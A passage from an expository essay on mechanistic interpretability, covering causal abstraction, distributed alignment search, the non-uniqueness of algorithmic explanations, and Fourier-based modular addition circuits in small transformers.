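which is 1 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle. Someone who wants to explain the prices can treat this neuron's output as a single unit. Someone who wants to explain how the network recognises a blue square needs "blue" and "square" as well.

Whether a unit is atomic therefore depends partly on the level of detail the question calls for. Once the question is fixed, the network largely determines whether splitting a unit gives a better answer. If the question is how the first network chooses its two words, "blue square" isn't atomic, even for someone who prefers larger units. Researchers still have to weigh accuracy against brevity, because a split can make an explanation more accurate but also longer.

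The size of an SAE's dictionary limits how many latents the SAE can learn, and the sparsity penalty then influences whether they are parts or compounds. These effects don't depend on what anyone wants to explain, so dictionary size is not a grain in this sense. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever works best for the task. That is sensible for choosing a tool, but the latents of the best-performing SAE could still be compounds at the grain of the task. To find out, researchers need a hypothesis about which variables the network computes and how later layers use them.

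## Variables of an algorithm: matching a feature to a step in the computation

A variable in a program holds a value that one step sets and later steps use. If a feature is a computational primitive, it should likewise carry a particular value from the components that produce it to the components that use it. An ablation can show that later components depend on the feature, but not which value they get from it or what they do with that value. *Causal abstraction* is a way to make a precise, testable claim that a feature plays the role of a particular variable.

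### Swapping values between inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce the method with a network that takes three digits and outputs their sum. A person might do this in two steps:

S = a + b

output = S + c

To test whether the network does the same, researchers need a candidate algorithm (these two lines), a map from each variable to a part of the network, and experiments that change a variable and its matching part in the same way. These experiments, called *interchange interventions*, are activation patches whose results the algorithm predicts.

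For example, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation at the supposed location of S with the activation from a run on (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S changes from 3 to 9 while c stays at 3, so the network should output 12.

Let τ be the function that translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every change i to the mapped parts,

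τ(network's state on x after change i) = algorithm's state on τ(x) after change τ(i).

In practice, researchers only try changes that copy a value from another input.

A single swap proves little, because different variables can lead to the same output. If the location held b + c instead, the swap above would replace 5 with 11, and the output would again be 1 + 11 = 12. Taking the value from (4, 6, 9) distinguishes the possibilities. The next table compares this swap with mean ablation, assuming that the digits are independent and equally likely, and that a later step adds the location's value to the remaining digit.

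| What the location holds | Expected squared error after mean ablation | Output on (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 16.5 | 13 |
| b + c | 16.5 | 16 |
| a + c | 16.5 | 15 |

Ablation does the same damage in every row, because any two digits have the same total variance. The swap gives a different output in each row, so it tests which value the location carries. It would also reveal a constant, such as a massive activation, because copying a constant from another input changes nothing.

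Activations at the location of S might also correlate with c, but the swap still gives 13 as long as later steps don't use this correlation. Unlike a probe, the test therefore detects only the information that the location passes on to later steps.

*Interchange accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Three digits give 1,000 inputs, or a million ordered pairs to test. A location that plays no part in the computation would still score 6.7%, because two pairs of digits sometimes have the same sum. This baseline is often around 50% for a yes-or-no task, so interchange accuracy is hard to interpret without it.

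The framework is general. Researchers can write any program as a causal model, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, though with large networks they usually have to settle for an approximate match. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe activation patching, circuit analysis, concept erasure and sparse autoencoders in the same terms.

### Learning the map

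The map is the difficult part, since a variable may not line up with particular neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. Their network computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

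Suppose we map x₁ to the first neuron and x₂ to the second. On the input (0, 1), the neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is "false". If we replace the first neuron's value with its value on (1, 1), which is 0.60, the neurons sum to 1.54 and the output is still "false". The same change in the algorithm makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs "true". The map fails because the two outputs differ.

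The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so if we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the new axes hold exactly x₁ and x₂. If we copy the value on the x₁ axis from (1, 1) and then reapply the 20-degree rotation, the neurons become (0.60, 1.28). Their total is 1.88, which produces "true", as the algorithm predicts. Rotations a degree or two away from this one also pass, because the test only checks whether the total exceeds 1.8.

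Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues used to find single directions, learns such a rotation for a whole layer:

1. Run the network on two inputs and rotate both activations at the chosen layer.
2. Copy the axes assigned to a variable from one rotated activation to the other.
3. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch.

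The leftover axes should hold only activity that doesn't affect the behaviour, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

DAS reached 100% interchange accuracy on two tasks, but the results support different conclusions. One network judged whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. For each pair, DAS found a variable for whether its objects were equal. Geiger and colleagues could not break these variables down into the identities of the objects, which suggests that the network had already computed equality at the point where DAS found them.

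The other network predicted whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by one word. DAS found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But this variable did break down into the identities of the two words. The network had stored both words together and may not yet have compared them. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the network has already carried out the step the variable's name describes.

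### Price ranges in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an extended version of DAS to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked the model to answer "yes" only if the amount was in the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The team tested four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly:

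| Variables in the algorithm | Best interchange accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a single variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

To see how a swap distinguishes these algorithms, suppose the main prompt has a range of $2 to $6 and an amount of $1, and the other prompt has a range of $3 to $8 and an amount of $5. Copying the value of "above the lower price" from the other prompt should change the answer from "no" to "yes", because $1 is also below $6. Copying the midpoint should leave the answer at "no", because $1 is $4.50 away from the new midpoint of $5.50, and half the width of the original range is only $2.

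The algorithms that check boundaries matched or slightly exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy. The other algorithms scored clearly lower, but they still closed about 40–50% of the gap between their baseline and Alpaca's accuracy, so partial success is easy to get. Each score is also the highest found across several layers, token positions and training runs.

The tests on new prompts are more convincing. Wu and colleagues learned a map for the lower-price variable using only prompts with the price range $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on prompts with the range $2.51 to $5.51. Interchange accuracy was 0.94 on the original range and 0.95 on the new one. For the algorithm with both checks, accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when the team put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

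They also ran the method on a network of the same design with random weights. Some of the maps it found had an interchange accuracy of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. The accuracy of these maps fell to 0% on the new prompts.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but causal abstraction only requires a map that can be reversed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a further restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, at least for swaps between real inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

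- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The activations at every layer differ for every pair of different inputs.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumption that activations differ for all inputs does much of the work. Suppose a network really does add a and b first, and a later layer holds (a + b, c). This layer can't distinguish (1, 2, 3) from (2, 1, 3), so no map can recover b + c from it. But suppose the network leaves a tiny trace of b, so that the layer holds

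(a + b + 0.000001b, c).

On (1, 2, 3) the activation is (3.000002, 3), from which a flexible map can recover all three digits and define a variable b + c, here equal to 5. When researchers replace this 5 with the 15 from (4, 6, 9), the reversed map can produce an activation that makes the network output 1 + 15 = 16. The network now appears to compute a + (b + c), but the map used the trace to separate b from a, which the network's later layers never did.

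Such traces may be common. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly gives different activations for different inputs.

They also trained flexible maps, which were reversible neural networks, on language models from the Pythia family. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm had one variable, for whether the names appear in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, and could also fit the algorithm to the two smallest models, which fail at the task even after training. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in practice a flexible map could succeed on a network that does not.

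One algorithm for comparing two pairs of objects, which carried the first object forward to the last step, was hard to match. Its interchange accuracy stayed around 50% even with flexible maps, probably because the maps Sutter and colleagues used were too small. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

### Several algorithms in one small network

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Suppose a layer holds a, b and c in separate neurons, and one later neuron adds all three at once. On the input (1, 2, 3), we replace the activation's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from (4, 6, 9). This raises a + b from 3 to 10, so the activation becomes (4.5, 5.5, 3) and the output is 13. Replacing the component along (0, 1, 1)/√2 instead gives (1, 7, 8) and an output of 16. The algorithms (a + b) + c and a + (b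 + c) predict these two outputs, respectively, and their predictions match the network's outputs for every pair of inputs. Both algorithms therefore have perfect interchange accuracy, although the network never adds two of the digits before the third.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many combinations of simpler operations compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

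In one search, they started with two candidate algorithms, tested them against every group of neurons, and found 159 maps with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In the other, they started with the network, ran each possible part of it alone, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they could label each circuit's neurons with logical operations in about 536 ways that were consistent with the activations.

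Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on more logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, up to about four tasks. In the experiments on size, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect map.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so two neurons that carry copies of one signal can produce several maps that count as incompatible. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. But copied signals can't explain why two different algorithms both had perfect maps in the same network.

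It is unclear how far the result extends to large models, which nobody can search exhaustively. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone, so the problem goes beyond logical operations on two inputs.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps. They tested this on networks whose algorithm they had chosen. Given three statements p, q and r, the task was to decide whether

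(p and q) or (q and r)

is true. This is equivalent to "q and (p or r)", which has different intermediate variables. They trained one network to hold the variables of the longer formula in particular neurons, and another to hold those of the shorter one. With a rotation as the map, the correct algorithm scored essentially 100% in each case, while its rival scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With a flexible map, both algorithms scored almost 100% in both networks.

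Rotations can identify the right algorithm when flexible maps can't. But the test favours rotations, because the training had put each variable in its own set of neurons. A network that trains freely might store a variable nonlinearly, as Fel and colleagues' small network did with a feature they kept deleting, and a rotation could then miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, so researchers have to justify using only rotations with other evidence about how the network stores information.

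### New inputs and shorter descriptions

Another reply is to require the map to work on new inputs, but the kind of new input matters. The perfect scores on random Pythia models came from new sentences with the same names as the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on entirely new names, flexible maps failed on the random version but still scored 100% on the trained one. The algorithm treats all names alike, so a map that depends on particular names has probably learned something other than the algorithm. On Alpaca, also, only the maps for the trained model kept working when the prompt changed.

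This is good evidence that a trained network contains something a random one lacks, but it doesn't always distinguish between algorithms. In the network that adds three digits at once, for example, both ways of grouping the digits pass the test on every possible input.

We could also choose the explanation with the shortest total description, counting the algorithm, the map and a list of errors. Suppose a simple map takes 100 bits to describe and is right on 90% of 1,000 swaps. Listing its errors takes about 469 more bits, for a total of 569. A complex map that makes no errors but takes 10,000 bits is longer, so we choose the simple one. With a million swaps, the simple map's errors take about 469,000 bits, so the complex map gives the shorter description.

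The preference therefore depends on how many cases we want to explain and on what counts as simple, since even the rotation for one layer of Alpaca is a table of 16.8 million numbers. Researchers who study probes had a similar debate about accuracy and complexity, which Sutter and colleagues say was never resolved. Méloux and colleagues found that they couldn't use simplicity to single out one explanation in their networks, and doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise successful account.

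### Whether a network has one true algorithm

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that these methods have something definite to find. They reason that a network that performs well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data, and that the internal structure that exploits those regularities is the reason for its outputs. They call the ideal account of behaviour in terms of this structure the network's *ur-explanation*. Another explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's at each layer.

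A faithful explanation must do more than get the outputs right. For example, an explanation that mentions logarithms would be faithful to the earlier network that multiplied by adding them, but not to its retrained version, even though both give the same products. This would be true whatever the explanation was used for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must contain information about the property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. A probe tests the first condition and an ablation tests the second. An interchange intervention can test the third, because it gives the network a specific false value and checks whether the network behaves as if that value were correct.

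Their argument makes it plausible that an explanation can predict a network's outputs and still be wrong about its internal steps. It is less successful at showing that only one explanation is right. They say a network's ur-explanation is unique, but they don't defend this in the body of their paper. Checking whether an explanation's steps match the activations also requires a map between them, so the problem of flexible maps applies here too.

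Others think researchers can do without uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Wu and colleagues partly relied on this view when they defended DAS against the charge that its directions can be illusions. The view is also close to Chan's advice to choose a description that suits the purpose. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what people already understand and what they want to do. For example, guaranteeing that a system is safe requires a more precise account than only steering it.

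The purpose of an explanation can reasonably determine its level of detail. The two successful algorithms for Alpaca don't conflict, because one specifies how the model checks the lower price and the other also specifies how it checks the upper one. But Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the type of explanation fixed and still found different algorithms that passed. For the network that adds three digits at once, wanting to control the output is a reason to accept either grouping, but it doesn't make either one a step in the computation.

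More experiments can sometimes settle such cases. If the network adds a and b before it uses c, there should be a layer where changing a + b changes the output as predicted, but no simple map can recover a and b separately. A network that adds a, b and c all at once has no such layer. Geiger and colleagues made a similar check when they tried to break their variables down into the identities of the objects.

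When no experiment distinguishes the remaining algorithms, a claim about a variable they share is safer than a claim about any one of them. Both successful algorithms for Alpaca check whether the amount is above the lower price, so this check is a better candidate for a primitive than the midpoint or the whole range. An untested algorithm might still do equally well without it.

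## Modular addition: the tests applied to one well-studied network

The best-understood candidates for computational primitives come from networks that learn modular addition. Given two numbers a and b, such a network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Clock arithmetic uses p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113, so the correct answer for 100 and 50 is 37.

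This network is a very favourable case for the tests. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check a claim on all of them, and the mathematics of the task is well understood. The network also generalises. The team trained it on 30% of the input pairs, which it first memorised. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer the other pairs almost perfectly too, which a lookup table of the training pairs couldn't do.

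### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on circles. Choose a whole number k, the *frequency*, and let w = 360k/p degrees. The network turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa, and does the same for b. The angle of the sum then follows from two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

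An angle that passes 360 degrees starts again from zero, just as a sum that passes p does. To score a possible answer c, the output weights combine the two results into

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

For example, if p = 5 and k = 1, then w is 72 degrees. The angles for a = 3 and b = 4 are 216 and 288 degrees. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the angle for the number 2.

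| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With p = 113, a single frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), which is a reason to use a third. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

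The weights support this account independently of any ablation. The weights from the 512 MLP neurons to the output transmit almost nothing except activity along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Over all inputs, the sine or cosine of the summed angle explains 93% to 98% of the variance in activity along each direction.

### Removing the frequencies

A *Fourier transform* rewrites the network's output scores as a sum of waves, with 56 possible frequencies when p = 113. Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

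They also edited the MLP's activations. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. Deleting those ten raised it to 5.27, compared with 4.73 for giving every answer the same probability. Losing information needn't raise the loss above 4.73, so the remaining signals must also have pushed the output toward wrong answers.

The same pattern appeared in four networks trained from other random seeds:

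| Seed | Key frequencies | Loss, intact | Key frequencies removed | All others removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

This removal test is unusually clean because each wave averages zero over the full set of inputs, so zero ablation and mean ablation are equivalent. Removing a single unused frequency is a weak control because it carries so little of the output, but removing all the unused frequencies together is a strong one.

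The team chose the ten MLP directions because the output weights use almost nothing else, so deleting them was bound to leave the output with almost no useful signal. The more informative finding is that there are only ten such directions and that they line up with sines and cosines.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can use these circles in two ways. In the *clock* algorithm, attention multiplies sines and cosines as in the identities above. In the *pizza* algorithm, the network averages the points for a and b and computes the answer from their midpoint, which lies inside the circle.

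On a 12-hour clock, 0 and 4 sit at 0 and 120 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60 degrees. On the clock, 6 and 10 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 240 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 120 degrees (after subtracting a full turn from the second), the position of 4. A pizza network therefore needs to double an angle, and ReLU neurons can do this approximately without multiplying two inputs.

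The weakness of the pizza algorithm is that opposite points have their midpoint at the centre. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both end up there, although their sums differ. In general the midpoint lies at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, so a pizza network's scores follow

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)),

while a clock network's scores lack the first factor.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. That network's scores for right answers varied mostly with the distance between a and b, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while the ordinary network's scores mostly did not vary with that distance. As the team increased attention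 from constant to ordinary, networks switched from one pattern to the other, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention.

### Three accounts of the middle layer

Neither algorithm explains how a layer of ReLU neurons performs the required computation. Nanda and colleagues had established the MLP's role by running every input and finding that the results fitted products of sines and cosines, but they didn't say how the neurons computed these products.

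Chan, a co-author of that paper, later conjectured that the MLP multiplies by taking a difference of squares:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

The identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 turns multiplication into a difference of squares. With x = 3 and y = 2, it gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. A ReLU layer can approximate a square with straight segments, so the proposal that the network multiplies this way was plausible.

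Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, a group that included Chan, arrived at a different answer. They studied constant-attention networks with p = 59, in which the MLP has to double the midpoint's angle θ. Each neuron has its own *phase* φ, an angle by which it shifts its input, and shifts its output by almost exactly 2φ. Adding up the neurons then approximates the area under a curve:

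∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − wc),

where φ runs over a full circle. Since 2θ is w(a + b), the right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the constant.

Five neurons with phases of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees are enough to show this. When θ and wc are both 0, the first neuron contributes 1, the second and fifth contribute 0.31 × (−0.81) = −0.25 each, and ReLU sets the other two to 0. The total is 0.5. Multiplying by the spacing between phases (a fifth of a circle, or 1.26 radians) gives 0.63, close to the exact value of 0.67. If wc is 180 degrees instead, so that c is as wrong as possible, the result is −0.63.

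In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved an upper bound on the error for all inputs without running them one by one. This bound was much looser, at 48% to 70%, which they attribute to not fully understanding how the network does the integration. Of 151 seeds, 100 produced networks in which each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. In those networks, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

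The explanation of the MLP changed while the evidence that the frequencies were necessary stayed the same. Deleting the directions for one frequency does the same damage whether the neurons multiply, subtract squares or approximate an integral. The ablations are therefore much better evidence that the network uses sines and cosines as variables than that it performs any particular operation on them. Yip and colleagues tested the integral account on constant-attention networks rather than on the original network, which had ordinary attention.

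### Whether one description covers both

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are less different than they seem. *On the geometry and topology of representations* looks at all the neurons that share a frequency, just before ReLU acts on them. Each one receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

If φ and φ′ are equal for every neuron, the group depends on only two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. If φ and φ′ vary independently, the group needs four numbers.

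Two numbers explained over 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network and, surprisingly, in the ordinary one as well. Zhong and colleagues had published the first as an example of a pizza and the second as an example of a clock. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave much the same result. The paper concludes that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Networks that received a and b side by side, without adding them first, used four numbers, but the two-number version is a simple projection of the four-number one.

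In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a more abstract description based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, if p is a product of whole numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, then a sum's remainders on division by those numbers determine its remainder on division by p. With p = 91 = 7 × 13, for example, a sum that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 leaves 10 on division by 91.

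Because 113 is prime, the network has no factors to use, but each frequency still narrows down the answer approximately. Frequency 14 gives high scores to the right answer and to answers 8 or 16 away from it. Frequency 35 gives high scores to the right answer and to answers 42 away. Only the right answer scores high at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus p, both in networks that others had classed as clocks and in those classed as pizzas.

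This description seems to cover both, but partly because it omits how a network computes each frequency's score. The 2025 findings about the first layer are stronger evidence against the original distinction. The networks' scores still depend on the distance between a and b to different degrees, though, and a full account has to explain why.

Scores can also mislead about which algorithm a network uses. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the total scores of their supposed pizza network, while the pizza formula explained 86%. They attribute this to a weaker wave that most neurons also carry at twice their main frequency, which helps with the opposite points that the pizza algorithm handles badly.

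### Redundancy among the frequencies

The key frequencies pass the removal test as a group, but each is only one of several contributors to the answer. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. Their ordinary network needed only three circles to reach 100% accuracy.

When p is prime, each circle is enough to determine the answer, because every possible sum has its own position on it. With frequency 14 alone, the right answer still scores highest, but it leads the next-highest answer by only about 0.002. The other frequencies widen the lead. McCracken and colleagues note that networks can solve the task with a single frequency, but that training rarely produces such solutions because their margins are so small.

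So removing frequency 14 reduces the network's confidence more than it removes information, and a sufficiently precise readout could recover the answer from any single remaining frequency. How necessary a frequency appears will depend on whether researchers measure loss or accuracy. In their main ablations, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies one at a time or all together. Removing pairs and triples would show how much each frequency's importance depends on the others.

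### Other seeds and further training

Particular frequencies clearly fail the test of other seeds. Of the five frequencies in the original network, 42 and 52 each appeared in one of the four other networks, and 14, 35 and 41 appeared in none.

We should expect this when p is prime. Suppose we rename every number n as the remainder of 3n when divided by p. Correct sums stay correct, since 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but a wave with frequency 42 under the old names has frequency 14 under the new ones. A suitable renaming can turn any frequency into any other, and the network has no information about the order of the numbers when training starts, so no frequency suits the task better than another. Consistent with this, Yip and colleagues found key frequencies spread roughly evenly over the possible values.

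The general method is much more reproducible. Nanda and colleagues found a version of it in every network they trained with weight decay that generalised, including two-layer networks and networks with other values of p. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports similar algorithms in networks whose weights can take only two or three values.

It may not be universal, though. Zhong and colleagues classified only 34% of their successful one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones, as having circular representations. A network could fail their strict threshold and still use sines and cosines, but some networks arranged the numbers along something closer to a line.

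The key frequencies also became necessary gradually during training. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs without using these frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them increased the loss on those pairs more and more, while the intact network's loss stayed flat, which shows that the network had changed how it computed answers it already got right.

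The main studies didn't block a frequency and then continue training. The renaming argument suggests that a network would learn to use other frequencies instead, so if the blocked frequency didn't return, that would be little evidence of whether the original network had used it.

### Rotation and splitting

The ten directions come in pairs, and the choice of axes within each pair is arbitrary. We could measure all angles from a different starting point and use cos(w(a + b) + t) and sin(w(a + b) + t) for any t. If we also rotate the output weights by the same amount, every score stays the same.

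Removing a single direction from one of these planes should also reduce performance by about the same amount at every angle, because the average of cos²(w(a + b) + t) over all sums is ½ whatever t is. Nanda and colleagues removed whole frequencies, so they didn't measure this directly. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle, so they don't favor any one axis either. The cosine direction is therefore not a primitive on its own, but the plane containing it remains a good candidate.

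The lack of a preferred axis may be particular to addition. In networks trained on modular multiplication, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) often found weights biased towards either sines or cosines, which would make one axis a better candidate for a primitive than the others.

Splitting a plane into its two axes also loses information the computation needs. The cosine alone is the same for sums of 2 and 111 (which is −2 on this circle), so the network needs the sine to tell them apart.

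A wide sparse autoencoder might split the planes into 113 latents, one for each possible sum. Like the latents for the nine coloured shapes, these would give a sparser description, but they would hide that the output weights apply the same rule to every sum.

Whether a frequency is atomic still depends on what we want to explain. A frequency is a sensible smallest unit for explaining how the output layer chooses an answer. Explaining how the MLP doubles an angle also requires the individual neurons, 44 of which mainly carried frequency 14 in the original network.

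### Role in the algorithm

The evidence about what the frequencies do in this network is stronger than the evidence about features in almost any other. Nanda and colleagues took the 433 neurons that best fitted a formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and replaced their activations with the formula's values. The loss rose by only 3%. When they kept only the parts proportional to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the loss fell by 77%. The network's success evidently comes from those quantities, and the rest of the neurons' activity is slightly harmful.

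Their main experiments didn't swap one frequency's values between inputs. If researchers replaced the frequency-14 values in a run with sum s with those from an input with sum s′, then under the algorithm each answer c should score cos(w(s′ − c)) at frequency 14 and cos(w(s − c)) at the other four. This prediction would probably hold at the output layer, because the earlier fits almost guarantee it. Making the swap before the MLP, where accounts of the computation have differed, would be more informative.

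The names of the variables may also need correcting. If a network uses the pizza algorithm, its main signal for one frequency is cos(w(a + b)) multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. A tidy program for addition would not need the second factor.

### Why language models are harder

Researchers had a complete list of candidate features for this network, the 56 possible frequencies, so they could remove each one and show that only five mattered. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, which also has too many possible inputs to test them all.

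The list came from mathematics that suits the task unusually well. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation* points out that even among modular operations, some have no known analytical algorithm to look for. For most of what a language model does, such as judging whether a sentence is sarcastic, we don't know what the right variables would be.

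The network's residual stream has 128 dimensions and the five frequencies need only ten of them, so they don't have to overlap as features in superposition do.

The results also depend on how the network is trained. Weight decay removed the memorised answers after the network had learned the general method, and without weight decay or other suitable regularisation, the network didn't generalise. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, networks used up to nine frequencies and their embeddings were no longer sparse. Memorising many facts is also useful for a language model, and those facts would remain alongside any general method it learned.

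Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took much manual work on a network with a single circuit, while larger models have many. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) describes even modular addition as still difficult to fully understand in transformers and large language models.

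## Units that are not single directions

In the modular addition network, the best candidates for primitives are planes that each represent a sine and a cosine. Language models also seem to use planes and curves, so such units may not be limited to tiny networks whose tasks suit circular representations. Some researchers now look for basic units in a network's weights instead of its activations.

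### Weekdays on a circle

Any two directions span a plane, so a plane isn't automatically one two-dimensional unit. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multidimensional feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either

- statistically independent of each other, as latitude and longitude might be, or
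- never active at the same time, like separate directions for different breeds of dog.

Real features rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. They test for independence by rotating the axes to find the angle at which the two coordinates share the least information. They test for parts that are never active together by finding the narrow band that contains the most points. If seven equally common dog breeds each have their own axis, six of them have a value of zero on the seventh's axis, so a band around zero contains 86% of the points. By contrast, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a narrow band can contain at most two of them, or 29%.

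The team looked for candidates by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, three represented the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a score that combines the two tests. The team doesn't know whether other high-scoring groups are features that nobody has understood yet.

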